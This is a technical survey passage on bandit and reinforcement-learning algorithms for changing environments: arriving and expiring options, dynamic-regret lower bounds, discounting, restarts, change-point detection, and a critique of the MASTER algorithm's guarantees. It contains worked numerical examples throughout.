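*Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, 2020) studies an extreme case, in which up to one new option arrives in each round and none ever leaves. Each option's reward probabilities stay fixed. Dynamic regret here counts only the options available in each round, so missing an option that has yet to arrive adds no regret. One example is a question-and-answer site deciding which answer to display first. Users keep posting new answers, and the site can learn how good an answer is only by showing it and counting endorsements.

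Standard learners can fail when new options are added, even if the best option is present from the start. Suppose one option arrives per round and each is slightly worse than the one before. UCB1 tries every new option once, so it spends every round on the latest arrival and never returns to the first. If the mean rewards fall evenly from 1 to 0 over the run, it collects about half the reward it would have collected by choosing the first option every round.

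A learner could avoid this by ignoring some of the newcomers. Ghalme and colleagues proved that this is not enough in general. In their example, T options arrive over T rounds. All have a mean reward of 1/2 except one, whose mean is higher by Δ, and this best option is equally likely to arrive in any round. Since every option has the same chance of being the best, we can assume that the learner tries the first g options to arrive and ignores the rest. It then faces two kinds of loss:

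1. With probability g/T, the best option is among those it tries. To find it, the learner has to rule out the other g − 1. By the bound from Lai and Robbins, this takes about η ln T tries for each, where η depends on Δ.
2. Otherwise the best option arrives later, and the learner loses Δ in every round from then on.

Together, the expected loss is roughly

Δ · [η g² ln T / T + (T − g)² / (2T)]

A small g makes the second term large, and a large g makes the first term large. The best compromise is g = T / (1 + 2η ln T), where the loss is

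(ΔT/2) · 2η ln T / (1 + 2η ln T)

This grows in proportion to T. For long runs it approaches ΔT/2, which is also the expected loss of a learner that picks the first option forever. The figure of η ln T tries applies only to learners with low regret. A learner could decide on less evidence, but it would then reject the best option with a probability that doesn't shrink as the run gets longer, so its loss would still be proportional to T.

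The difficulty comes from noisy rewards combined with the number of options. If one try were enough to recognize the best option, the learner could try each new option when it appears and lose nothing in this example. With noisy rewards, it needs many tries per option, but there are as many options as rounds, so it can't test them all enough.

### If the best option comes early

Sublinear regret becomes possible again if the best option is likely to arrive early. The algorithm that Ghalme and colleagues propose, BL-MOSS, considers only the first k options and ignores all later ones. Among those k it uses an existing rule called MOSS, which resembles UCB1 but has the bonus

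√(max(ln(T / (k·s)), 0) / s)

Here s is again the number of times the learner has tried the option, and the bonus drops to zero once s reaches T/k. With k options, the regret of MOSS is at most 6√(kT). The learner also loses up to 1 per round if the best option arrives after the first k, so the total loss is at most about

6√(kT) + T · (probability that the best option arrives after round k)

The choice of k therefore depends on how quickly this probability falls. Suppose the chance that the best option arrives after round t is below e^(−λt), for a constant λ. The regret is then of order √(T ln T). With λ = 0.1 and a million rounds, BL-MOSS considers only the first 50 of the million options. The chance of missing the best one is below 0.7%, and the bound on the regret is about 49,000.

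Under a weaker condition, the chance falls only as t^(−β), and the regret is of order T^((1 + β)/(1 + 2β)). For β = 1, the exponent is 2/3, and BL-MOSS considers 100 options out of a million. For β = 0.25, the exponent is 0.83, and it considers 10,000. In simulations of up to a million rounds with β = 0.25, the measured exponent was 0.8, close to the theoretical limit of 0.83.

These conditions are strong. With a fixed λ, the best option almost certainly arrives within the first few dozen rounds, however long the run lasts, so the assumption makes nearly all later arrivals irrelevant. If the best option comes late, BL-MOSS never tries it. The designer must also know the length of the run and have at least an estimate of λ or β.

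Ghalme and colleagues defend the assumption with data on when people post. If the qualities of the options are independent draws from a uniform distribution, the chance that the best one has arrived by a given time equals the share of all options that have arrived by then. On Amazon, Steam and StackExchange, most of the reviews or answers for a typical popular product or question came early. Reviews of Amazon gift cards were an exception. The data measure time in calendar months, whereas the theory measures it in opportunities to display a review, so the comparison also assumes that the number of views stays fairly steady.

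### If new options are rarer

In many applications, new options arrive slowly enough to test each one. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (Zheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) gives the example of targeted drugs and immunotherapies for non-small cell lung cancer. US regulators had approved one of these by 2003 and 36 by 2025, so a trial limited to the drugs available in 2006 would miss most of today's treatments.

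Their algorithm, UCB-AA, divides the run into stages. Options that arrive during one stage wait until the next to be screened. The learner first tries each new option a few times, enough to detect a large gap, and then more times to detect smaller ones. Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many tries. The learner drops a new option as soon as the highest plausible value of its mean is below the lowest plausible value of some other option's mean. The learner doesn't need to try the established options again during screening. New options that pass join the established ones in a full comparison, in which the learner can drop any option.

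If at most K options can arrive over T rounds, the regret is at most of order √(K ln K · T), provided that the best available option doesn't improve too abruptly. The average loss per round therefore goes to zero if K grows more slowly than T / ln T. If options keep arriving at a constant rate, however low, K grows in proportion to T and the bound doesn't guarantee this.

A learner with low regret will lose some reward even when every new option is worse than one it already has, because it must test each new option in case it is better. For new options that are clearly worse, Zheng and colleagues proved that the total loss grows at least in proportion to the number of new options times the logarithm of the number of rounds left after the last one is added.

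Whether the screening reduces regret in practice is less clear. In simulations of 60,000 rounds with a new option about every 200 rounds, UCB-AA picked clearly inferior options much less often than a version of UCB1 that admits new options immediately. But a version of MOSS that also admits them immediately had about the same regret as UCB-AA, and sometimes slightly less when many options were nearly tied. The clearer benefit of UCB-AA is that it leaves a short list of options, which matters when keeping each one available takes a lot of resources.

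### Learning from similar options

So far, the learner has had to try a new option to learn anything about it. If the new option resembles old ones, evidence about the old ones can help the learner judge it.

In *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms*, Qi, Guo and colleagues (2025) link two options if their mean rewards differ by less than a fixed margin. When the learner picks an option, it also sees the rewards of all linked options. A new option arrives in every round, and the learner immediately sees its links to existing options.

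They assume that the mean rewards of arriving options are drawn independently from one distribution. Every arrival is then equally likely to be the best of the whole run, as in the impossibility proof of Ghalme and colleagues. But the best available option rarely changes, because the option that arrives in round t beats all earlier ones with probability 1/t. Over a million rounds, this adds up to only about 14 changes on average.

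The first algorithm, Double-UCB, keeps a set of representative options, no two of which are linked. It picks the representative with the highest upper confidence bound, then picks the option with the highest bound among those linked to it. An untried option has an infinite bonus, so the algorithm tries every new option linked to the chosen representative. If mean rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the margin is 0.05, at least 2.4% of new options fall between 0.025 and 0.05 below the best option. Each of these adds at least 0.025 to the regret, so regret grows linearly.

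The second algorithm, Conservative-UCB, changes the last step. Within the neighborhood, it subtracts the bonus from the average instead of adding it, so it favors options it has observed many times. It can learn about a new option without trying it, because picking a linked option also reveals the new option's reward. Once the new option has a good enough record, the algorithm switches to it. The regret is of order √(T ln T) · ln T, whether the mean rewards are uniformly or normally distributed.

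This success depends on unusually good information. Qi and colleagues mention a music service that can infer from a user's reaction to one song whether the user would like a very similar one. In their model, however, the learner observes the second reaction instead of inferring it. Qi and colleagues also give a version of Conservative-UCB that doesn't know the links in advance, but its regret bound depends on the smallest difference between any two mean rewards, which becomes tiny as options accumulate.

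Similarity between actions can also help in a Markov decision process, where the learner has to find out in which states a new action is useful. In *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019) studied a process whose states and rewards stay the same while new actions arrive between episodes. A policy usually has a separate output for each action, so every new action adds an untrained output. Their method, LAICA, instead assumes that each action corresponds to a point in a hidden space and that nearby actions lead to similar next states. One part of the policy uses the state to select a point in this space, and a second part turns that point into one of the available actions.

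When new actions arrive, the learner proceeds in two steps:

1. It extends the second part to cover the new actions. For this it looks at pairs of successive states and learns to predict which action led from one to the other. It needs no rewards for this step, which usually makes learning faster.
2. It keeps the second part fixed and improves the first part by trial and error, using rewards as usual.

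The learner still has to try the new actions to learn what they do. But once it has learned that a new action has nearly the same effect as an old one, it can reuse what it learned earlier about when that effect is valuable.

Chandak and colleagues also bound how much a learner can lose because some actions are not available yet. The loss is at most

γρd · R / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest possible reward, d measures how widely spaced the available actions are in the hidden space, and ρ is how strongly the next-state probabilities can vary with distance. If new actions keep arriving from all parts of the space, d shrinks to zero and further additions matter less and less. For γ = 0.9 the factor γ/(1 − γ)² is 90, so the actions have to be close together before the bound is informative.

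The tests of LAICA used a maze with 256 possible moves and two simulated recommendation systems, one for 1,498 video tutorials and the other for 1,843 tools in editing software. The simulated users were based on records of 29 million and 1.75 billion clicks. In each test, the learner began with a random fifth of the actions and received the rest in four batches. One baseline started learning from scratch after each addition, and the other kept its policy and added outputs for the new actions. The better version of LAICA performed almost twice as well as both baselines on all three tasks.

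LAICA was ahead before the first batch of new actions arrived, so part of this advantage doesn't come from how it handles them. The random split also helped LAICA, because each new batch resembled the actions it already had. Chandak and colleagues don't expect the method to work well when new actions, such as tutorials on a new topic, are unrelated to the old ones.

### Options that come and go

Options can also disappear, temporarily or permanently. *Regret Bounds for Sleeping Experts and Bandits* (Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma, 2010) considers a fixed set of options of which only some are available in each round, as when a shop runs out of a product. Because the single best option is sometimes unavailable, the paper instead compares the learner with the best ranking of all options, where one always picks the highest-ranked option available.

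The learner therefore has to know more than which option is best. Suppose three options have mean rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. If the first is always available, the learner never needs to know which of the other two is better. If the first is sometimes missing, it does, and a gap of 0.1 takes many tries to detect. The lowest achievable regret is of order

ln T · Σᵢ 1 / (μᵢ − μᵢ₊₁)

where μ₁, μ₂ and so on are the mean rewards in descending order. The sum is 1/0.3 + 1/0.1, or about 13. In the ordinary bandit, where each option's gap to the best one matters, the corresponding sum is 1/0.3 + 1/0.4, or about 6. Kleinberg and colleagues adapted UCB1 to this problem and showed that its regret is within a constant factor of the minimum.

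An option added late is a special case of an option that is only sometimes available. For example, it might be missing for the first million rounds and available in every round after that. So if the total number of options is fixed, a learner can handle late arrivals with only logarithmic regret. This guarantee no longer helps when the number of options grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

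In the "mortal bandits" model of Chakrabarti and colleagues (2008), as Qi and colleagues describe it, each option expires for good after a limited lifetime and a new one replaces it. The natural comparison is with the best option still available, but the learner has to keep exploring, and its average loss can't be expected to fall to zero. Chakrabarti and colleagues therefore bounded the average regret per round.

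A simple example shows the size of this permanent loss. Suppose a fresh option is always at hand and gives the same reward on every try, an amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each option expires after L tries. One try reveals everything about an option, so the learner only has to decide whether to keep it or move on. If ρ is the best achievable average reward, the learner should keep an option that pays more than ρ and drop one that pays less. On average over all fresh options, the bad ones cost ρ²/2 for one round, and the good ones gain (1 − ρ)²/2 in each of L rounds. At the best achievable average these balance, so

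ρ = √L / (1 + √L)

When options last for 100 tries, the learner's average reward is about 0.91, even though options with rewards of almost 1 keep arriving. When options last for 10,000 tries, the average is 0.99. A longer run improves neither average, because every good option the learner finds expires and it has to search again.

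## How well can any learner do when rewards keep changing?

After a single change, a learner has the rest of the run to recover. If rewards keep changing, the next change may come before the learner has recovered from the last one, and then some loss is unavoidable whatever rule it follows. The size of this loss depends on how often and how far the rewards move.

### Measuring change

When rewards keep changing, the right measure is dynamic regret, which compares the learner's total reward with what it would have earned by picking the best option in each round. Suppose two options swap rewards of 1 and 0 every 1,000 rounds. Over a long run, a learner that always picks the first option has almost no ordinary regret, which compares it with the best single option, but it misses half the available reward.

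Dynamic regret is a much harder standard to meet. If the best option changed at random every round, no learner could keep its dynamic regret sublinear. A guarantee is possible only if the changes are limited, and researchers mostly use one of two limits.

The number of change points, Γ, suits rewards that jump and then stay put. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, instead limit the total movement of the mean rewards by a variation budget, V:

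Σₜ maxₖ |μₜ₊₁(k) − μₜ(k)| ≤ V

Here μₜ(k) is the mean reward of option k in round t, and only the option whose mean changes most in a round counts toward the budget. If an option's mean falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the fall uses 0.5 of the budget whether it happens in one step or in 1,000 small steps. The number of change points, however, rises from one to 1,000.

### The best achievable rates

In a stationary bandit with K options and T rounds, the lowest worst-case regret any learner can guarantee is of order √(KT). UCB1's logarithmic bound is consistent with this because it applies to a fixed gap between the options, whereas in the worst case the gap is so small that T rounds are barely enough to detect it.

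With Γ change points, the rate becomes √(KΓT). If the run is divided into Γ equal stretches, each with a new, equally hard bandit, the learner loses about √(KT/Γ) per stretch, or √(KΓT) in total.

With a variation budget, the rate is

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

Besbes and colleagues proved that no learner can beat this order for any V between 1/K and T/K. Their proof uses a random environment that teaches the learner almost nothing of lasting value:

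1. Cut the run into blocks of B rounds. In each block, one option has a mean reward of 1/2 + ε and all others have 1/2. A new random draw picks the good option for every block, so earlier blocks provide no clue.
2. Make ε about √(K/B). In B rounds, the learner can try each option about B/K times, and an average over so few tries has a random error of about the same size as ε. The learner can't reliably find the good option before the block ends.
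3. It therefore loses about ε in a large share of all rounds, or roughly T√(K/B) in total.
4. Shorter blocks make this loss larger, but every new block uses ε of the variation budget. The shortest blocks that the budget allows have B = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3) rounds. Putting this into step 3 gives the rate.

For ten options, a million rounds and V = 1, the construction has about 46 blocks of 21,500 rounds. In each block, the best option leads by about 0.02. A loss of that size in every round adds up to about 21,500.

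| Environment (K = 10, T = 1,000,000) | Order of the unavoidable regret | Average per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 3,200 | 0.003 |
| 10 change points | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 change points | 100,000 | 0.1 |
| V = 1 | 21,500 | 0.02 |
| V = 1,000 | 215,000 | 0.2 |
| V = 100,000 (= T/K) | 1,000,000 | 1 |

These figures leave out constants, so they are useful for comparison but not as predictions. In the stationary case, for example, the proven lower bound is √(KT)/20, or about 160.

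One jump of size 1 also uses a variation budget of 1, but with a single change point the rate is only about 3,200. The rate for V = 1 is much higher because the same budget also allows 46 changes of about 0.02 each, which are far harder to notice. With Γ = 46, √(KΓT) is also about 21,500, so the two formulas match in this case.

In the last row, the blocks last only ten rounds, just long enough to try each option once, so no option stays best long enough for the learner to identify it. But the total loss grows in proportion to T even when V is a much smaller fixed fraction of T. With V = T/1,000, the learner loses about 0.2 per round whether the run lasts a million rounds or a billion. If V stays at 1, the average loss per round falls to 0.002 over a billion rounds.

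### Constant step sizes

To come close to these rates, a learner has to forget old evidence at the right speed. The simplest way is to keep the step size α constant when updating an estimate:

new estimate = (1 − α) · old estimate + α · reward

After n more tries, the old estimate has a weight of (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.1, this weight is 0.53 after six tries and 0.48 after seven, so if rewards suddenly jump, the estimate takes seven tries to get more than halfway to the new level.

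The drawback is that the estimate never settles. Its random error levels off at √(α/(2 − α)) times that of a single observation. For α = 0.1, this equals the error of an average over only 19 observations.

| Estimate | Tries until it passes the midpoint of a jump | Lasting random error, for a success rate of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step size 0.1 | 7 | 0.115 |
| Step size 0.01 | 69 | 0.035 |
| Step size 0.001 | 693 | 0.011 |
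| Plain average over 10,000 tries | 10,000 | 0.005, and still shrinking |

A learner that uses a step size of 0.1 and tries two options equally often, one with a success rate of 0.5 and the other 0.6, will rank them in the wrong order roughly a quarter of the time. The convergence theorems don't cover this learner because its estimates keep fluctuating as it tracks the rewards, and a learner can't both track changing rewards well and converge.

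A constant step size removes belief inertia, but the learner still has to try the option that has changed. The ε-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 needed 5,000 rounds to notice an improvement because of 250 old zeros. With a constant step size of α = 0.1, it needs seven tries, which take about 140 rounds. If it tried the option only once every 1,700 rounds, seven tries would take about 12,000 rounds.

### Discounting and sliding windows

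Discounting makes evidence fade with time, whether or not the learner tries the option again. In each round, the learner multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor such as 0.999, so an observation from 1,000 rounds ago counts about 0.37 times as much as a new one. If the learner also uses these weights to compute an uncertainty bonus, as in discounted UCB, the bonus for an option it has stopped trying grows until it tries that option again. Discounting therefore counteracts infrequent sampling as well as belief inertia.

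A sliding window has a similar effect, but with a sharp cutoff. The learner uses only the observations from, say, the last 1,000 rounds.

Suppose option 1 always gives a reward of 0.5 and option 2 gives 0. A learner with this window and a bonus like UCB1's tries option 2 about 36 times in every 1,000 rounds, while UCB1 itself could go almost 120,000 rounds without trying it. But if option 2 never improves, the windowed learner makes about 36,000 useless tries in a million rounds and loses about 18,000 in reward, while UCB1 makes 108 tries and loses 54.

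The best way to forget old data depends on how the rewards change. Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026) point out in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs* that real environments often drift gradually, and that gradually reducing the weight of older data can then work better in practice than an abrupt restart.

### Restarting on a timetable

A learner can also discard everything it has learned and start again at regular intervals. Besbes and colleagues did this with an existing algorithm, Exp3, and used the resulting method, Rexp3, to show that their lower bound is achievable.

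Exp3 keeps a weight for every option. It picks a random option in a small share of rounds and otherwise picks options in proportion to their weights. After a reward, it raises the weight of the chosen option exponentially. The increase is larger if the option was unlikely to be picked, which makes up for how rarely such options are tried.

The best block length is (K ln K)^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3). For ten options, a million rounds and V = 1, this is about 28,500 rounds, and the learner picks at random in about 2% of them. For V = 1,000, it restarts every 285 rounds and picks at random 22% of the time. With the best block length, the regret is within a constant factor of (V · K ln K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), which is almost the same as the lower bound.

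The rate comes from balancing two losses. With blocks of B rounds, the learner loses about √(KB) per block because it starts learning from scratch each time, or T√(K/B) over the whole run. It also loses up to about BV because rewards change within blocks. Longer blocks reduce the first loss but increase the second, and the best compromise gives (KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3). *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the same balance for online advertising and similar problems, where the available options differ from round to round and the learner predicts their rewards from known features.

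Besbes and colleagues also analyzed Exp3.S, a method that never restarts. After every round it gives each option a tiny share of the total weight, so no option's weight falls too low to recover. They tested it on two options whose mean rewards rose and fell in opposite waves, with V fixed at 3 and runs of up to 300 million rounds. The learner switched to the better option soon after each time the means crossed, and its regret grew approximately as T^(2/3), as the theory predicts.

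Restarting on a fixed schedule is inefficient when the changes are few and large. With Γ changes, the learner can lose up to B in each of up to Γ blocks. The total loss is about T√(K/B) + ΓB, which is at best of order (KΓ)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) when B is chosen well. For one change in a million rounds with ten options, this is 21,500, although 3,200 should be possible. Wei and Luo (2021) report in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* that in problems more complex than the ordinary bandit, earlier methods with fixed restarts, windows or discount factors all face this limit, even if the designer knows the number of changes.

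### The price of readiness

A learner that prepares for changes does worse if none occur. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, calculated how much worse for a learner that divides its run into d equal blocks and restarts in each. For any such learner, there is a bandit with no changes at all on which its regret is at least

√(KdT) / 20

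The proof adds up known lower bounds. Worst-case regret over a block of T/d rounds is at least √(KT/d)/20, and this bound applies to each of the d blocks because the learner forgets everything when it restarts. The total is at least √(KTd)/20, which is √d times the lower bound without restarts, √(KT)/20. A learner that restarts 100 times therefore has about ten times as much regret in the worst case.

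This compares two lower bounds, each for its own hardest bandit. On an easier bandit the regret is smaller, but the factor can be much larger. For example, at the rate given by Lai and Robbins, a learner choosing between the two options with success rates of 0.5 and 0.6 needs about 680 tries of the worse option in a million rounds if it never restarts. If it restarts every 10,000 rounds, it needs about 450 tries in each of 100 blocks, or 45,000 in total, which is 66 times as many.

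In return, a single change can harm performance only in the block where it happens, here at most 10,000 rounds. UCB1 without restarts could lose about 465,000 after one badly timed change. Mendelson and Tadmor also show that this protection weakens if d stays fixed while the run gets longer. Each block remains the same share of the run, so the worst-case regret of learners such as UCB1 and ε-greedy is still proportional to T. To avoid this, the learner has to restart more times in longer runs.

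### Detecting a change

A learner can avoid most of this loss if it restarts only when the rewards have changed. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits* (Besson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) combines a UCB-type learner with a statistical test, the generalized likelihood ratio test, to detect these changes.

The learner keeps the full list of rewards from each option. After each new reward, the test considers every way of splitting this list into an earlier and a later part. For a split after the first k of n rewards, it computes

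k · D(earlier average, overall average) + (n − k) · D(later average, overall average)

where D is the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as in the bound by Lai and Robbins. The result is large if two separate averages explain the rewards much better than one. If it reaches a threshold for any split, the learner declares a change and restarts. A common threshold is ln(n^(3/2)/δ), where a smaller δ means fewer false alarms.

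In the ε-greedy example, the learner needed 250 rewards of 1 to outweigh 250 old rewards of 0. With δ = 0.01, the test raises an alarm at the third reward of 1. Small changes take far longer to detect. If an option's success rate is 0.5 over 10,000 tries and then rises to 0.6, the test needs about 1,000 more tries.

No test can detect a change in an option that the learner doesn't try. Besson and colleagues therefore add forced exploration, where the learner tries every option at regular intervals, however bad it looks. The designer has to choose how often, and the best frequency depends on how many changes there will be.

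### Not knowing how much will change

The methods so far come close to the best rates only if the designer knows Γ or V in advance, which is rare. AdSwitch, which Auer, Gajane and Ortner published in 2019, was among the first algorithms to come close without this knowledge. Its regret is of order √(KΓT), up to logarithmic factors.

AdSwitch drops an option once the evidence shows that it is worse than another, but it keeps checking dropped options at random times. For each check, it draws a size of change to look for, such as 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125, and tries the option about 1/size² times in a row. A check for a change of 0.5 takes about 4 tries, and one for 0.125 takes about 64. It checks for large changes more often, in proportion to their size. Whenever AdSwitch detects a change in any option, it restarts completely. In place of the unknown Γ, it uses the number of changes it has detected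 so far, so it checks more often after it has detected many changes.

The number of change points, Γ, can make the problem look harder than it is. If a bad option's success rate switches between 0.1 and 0.2 a thousand times, Γ is 1,000, but the learner doesn't need to react to any of these changes. Suk and Kpotufe (2021), in *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, showed that a learner can adapt to the number of significant changes without knowing that number. Their regret bound can therefore be much lower than one that depends on Γ.

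### MASTER

Wei and Luo designed their algorithm, MASTER, to work far beyond ordinary bandits. It adapts almost any learner that performs well in a stationary environment to a changing one. To do this, it runs many copies of the learner for different lengths of time. In a block of about a million rounds, one copy runs for the whole block and others start at random times, including about 32 that last 1,024 rounds each.

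In each round, only the copy with the shortest lifetime chooses and learns, while the others pause. Short copies serve to detect large changes quickly, and long copies to detect small ones. Every copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best reward currently available. MASTER restarts everything in either of two cases:

- a copy that has just finished earned much more than the lowest estimate since the block began, which suggests that some option has improved;
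- the rewards since the block began are much lower than the estimates, which suggests that the options the learner relies on have become worse.

The published regret bound is the smaller of √(ΓT) and V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms and factors such as K. It applies to several kinds of bandits and to some Markov decision processes, and the designer doesn't need to know Γ or V. In theory, not knowing them made regret almost no worse.

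Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, found that the two tests cannot detect anything in runs of practical length. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither test can measure a difference greater than 1. In a run of 100,000 rounds, however, the threshold is at least 34 for the test for improvements and at least 11 for the test for worse rewards. A run must have at least 1.24 billion rounds for both tests to work, though by the same formulas the test for worse rewards could work alone from about 80 million. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for a bandit with two options, the minimum for both tests rises to 143 billion rounds.

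Similarly, the regret bound guarantees nothing for runs of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds. With its constants and logarithms included, it exceeds T, the number of rounds, and no learner can lose more than 1 per round.

Simulations with five options and 100,000 rounds agreed with this analysis. MASTER declared no changes in any setting, although some runs contained more than 3,000. When the changes were fairly large, its regret was close to that of a simple learner that restarts at random in 5% of rounds. The method of Besson and colleagues was much better at finding changes of 0.1 to 0.4, declaring 8.3 on average in runs with ten. In a harder test, where each change made the worst option the best by at most 0.05, it declared only 1.2 out of ten on average.

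The proof of the bound may also be wrong. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) question a step that uses the probability that a short copy starts at a given time. This probability is easy to compute on its own, because coin flips at the beginning of the block determine when short copies start. But the step considers only times when the block is still running, and a block can end early because a short copy raised an alarm, so the fact that it is still running changes the odds that such a copy was scheduled. Gerogiannis and colleagues see no easy way to repair the proof. AdSwitch's guarantee for ordinary bandits doesn't depend on it.

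### Detection Augmented Learning

The same group also developed its own alternative, Detection Augmented Learning or DAL. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, keep the idea of adapting any stationary learner, but test the rewards directly instead of comparing them with a regret bound:

1. Try each option on a fixed list once and record the rewards. In problems with very many options, a short list can be enough if every relevant change would affect at least one option on it.
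2. Let the stationary learner choose for a long stretch, then go through the list again.
3. After each new record, run a change test such as the generalized likelihood ratio test. If it raises an alarm, clear all records and restart the learner.

DAL doesn't need to know the number, timing or size of the changes. For an ordinary bandit, its regret is of order √(K(Γ+1)T), up to logarithmic factors. This bound holds only if each change noticeably shifts the mean reward of some option on the list, and the changes are far enough apart for the test to collect evidence before and after each one.

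The theorem requires changes to be very far apart. Under its settings, forced tries initially make up a share √K / (2√T · (ln T)²) of all rounds, which is about 8 in a million with ten options and a million rounds. The learner would try each option once at the start, and the next forced tries would be due about 1.2 million rounds later, after the run has ended. If the test needs ten forced tries of each option before the first change, the run must last at least about 700 million rounds. So this guarantee, like MASTER's, doesn't cover runs of ordinary length.

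The evidence for DAL in shorter runs comes from experiments. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 rounds in nine kinds of bandit problems, with about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average and no required minimum gap between them. DAL generally had lower regret than the other methods. Its lead was largest when changes were rare. When changes were frequent, DAL missed more of them and its lead narrowed. In most of the experiments, the test for changes also used the rewards from the learner's own choices, which often revealed a change before the forced tries did.

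One real-world test involved choosing settings for a computer processor's prefetcher, which predicts what data a program will need next and loads it early. The best setting can change as the program moves from one task to another. The learner chose among 11 settings over 26,224 rounds, and its reward was the number of instructions completed per clock cycle, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Earlier work on this problem had used discounted UCB. DAL was the best method or close to it on this and eight other real datasets, including records of COVID-19 trials and clicks on advertisements.

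Restarting has a disadvantage when rewards drift. Gerogiannis and colleagues compared DAL with WeightUCB, the discounting method of Wang and colleagues, in three settings where rewards changed slightly every round. Although WeightUCB was given the true amount of variation in advance, its regret at the slowest drift was 7.3 times DAL's in one setting and 3.4 times in another. Slow drift is hard to distinguish from noise, so the recent past looks stationary and a stationary learner does well. With faster drift, WeightUCB overtook DAL in two of the three settings, probably because DAL's estimates became outdated before its test had enough evidence to trigger a restart.

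Which options the learner is forced to try also matters. In a separate experiment, the change-detection test could use only the forced tries, and the learner either went through the options in order or favored those that showed signs of a change. In runs of a million rounds, favoring those options cut the average detection delay from 7,482 rounds to 3,288 and reduced regret by 13%. In runs of 50,000 rounds, the learner found 6.3 of about 9.3 changes when it favored them and 5.1 when it went in order, but regret was almost the same.

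## What is different when actions have lasting consequences?

In a bandit, a changed reward affects the value of one option. In a Markov decision process, an action also influences which state comes next, so a changed reward in one state can alter the best action in states many steps away. After noticing the change, the learner also has to work out how it affects the best actions in those states, which takes more experience or computation.

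### One changed reward in a corridor

In one example, a learner can move left or right from each cell of a 19-cell corridor. Leaving at the left end, from cell 1, gives a reward of 10, and leaving at the right end, from cell 19, gives 1. All other moves give nothing, and the episode ends when the learner leaves. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the left exit is worth 10 × 0.9^(k−1) from cell k, and a right exit with reward R is worth R × 0.9^(19−k).

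Now let the reward at the right exit rise from 1 to 100.

| Cell | Value of heading left | Value of heading right, before | Value of heading right, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.15 | 15.0 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.39 | 38.7 |
| 19 | 1.5 | 1 | 100 |

Changing the reward for one action in one cell switches the best action from left to right in all 19 cells.

Q-learning stores a value for each move and corrects it only when the learner makes that move again. Suppose the learner is made to walk from cell 1 to the right exit repeatedly, with a step size of 1, so that each new observation fully replaces the old estimate. The first walk corrects the value of moving right in cell 19. The second corrects the value for cell 18, because moving right from there now leads to a cell with an up-to-date value. The value for cell 1 isn't corrected until the 19th walk.

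On its own, the learner would hardly ever make this walk. If it starts every episode in cell 1 and is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, it moves right with probability 0.05 at each step. Fewer than one episode in 10²⁴ then ends at the right exit. In a bandit with two options, the same learner tries the neglected option once every 20 rounds on average.

A model-based learner instead stores an estimate of each action's reward and next state. Once it has seen the reward of 100, it can replace one number in this model and recompute the values without moving. If it works backwards from the right exit, it needs 19 computations, which give values of 100, 90, 81 and so on. If it went through the cells from left to right, each sweep would carry the change back by only one cell, so it would need 19 sweeps, or 361 computations.

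Prioritized sweeping automatically searches for a good order in which to correct values. It first corrects the values that are most out of date, then the values of states that lead to those states. According to the cost analysis in *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each correction involves checking every known state-action pair that can lead to the corrected state. With ten actions per state and five possible next states per action, this means checking 50 pairs on average.

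A change in where actions lead can matter even more than a change in rewards. *Pausing Policy Learning in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a limit on how far the optimal value of any state can move between two times:

(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) · [B_r + r_max/(1 − γ) · B_p]

H is the number of steps, r_max is the largest reward, and B_r and B_p measure how much the rewards and the next-state probabilities have changed. For γ = 0.9, rewards of at most 1 and a long horizon, a change of 0.01 in the rewards can move a value by at most 0.1, while the same change in the probabilities can move it by up to 1.

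The model doesn't help the learner discover the change. If the learner never visits cell 19, the model still contains the old reward. If the learner does visit but averages the new reward with many old ones, belief inertia affects the model just as it affects a table of values.

### Learned models that failed to adapt

Deep-learning systems have to learn their models from experience, and for some years it was unclear whether they used those models in this way. In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) proposed a test of "local change adaptation" (LoCA), based on neuroscience experiments that look for planning in animals and people. The researchers found that MuZero, a DeepMind system that plans with a learned model, adapted much less well on this test than an ideal model-based learner would.

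Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) improved the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. It has three phases:

1. The learner trains throughout an environment with two goals, one giving a reward of 4 and the other 2.
2. The reward of 4 drops to 1. The learner continues to train, but only in a small area around that goal, which it cannot leave.
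3. The learner starts from all over the environment again. The question is whether it now heads for the goal that still gives 2.

A learner with a good model has all the information it needs by the end of phase 2. Yet two well-known deep model-based systems, PlaNet and DreamerV2, adapted poorly. A modified version of Dyna, a classic method that updates its values with experience simulated by its model, did adapt when it used a linear model. So planning with a learned model could work, and the deep systems adapted poorly because of how they learned and used their models.

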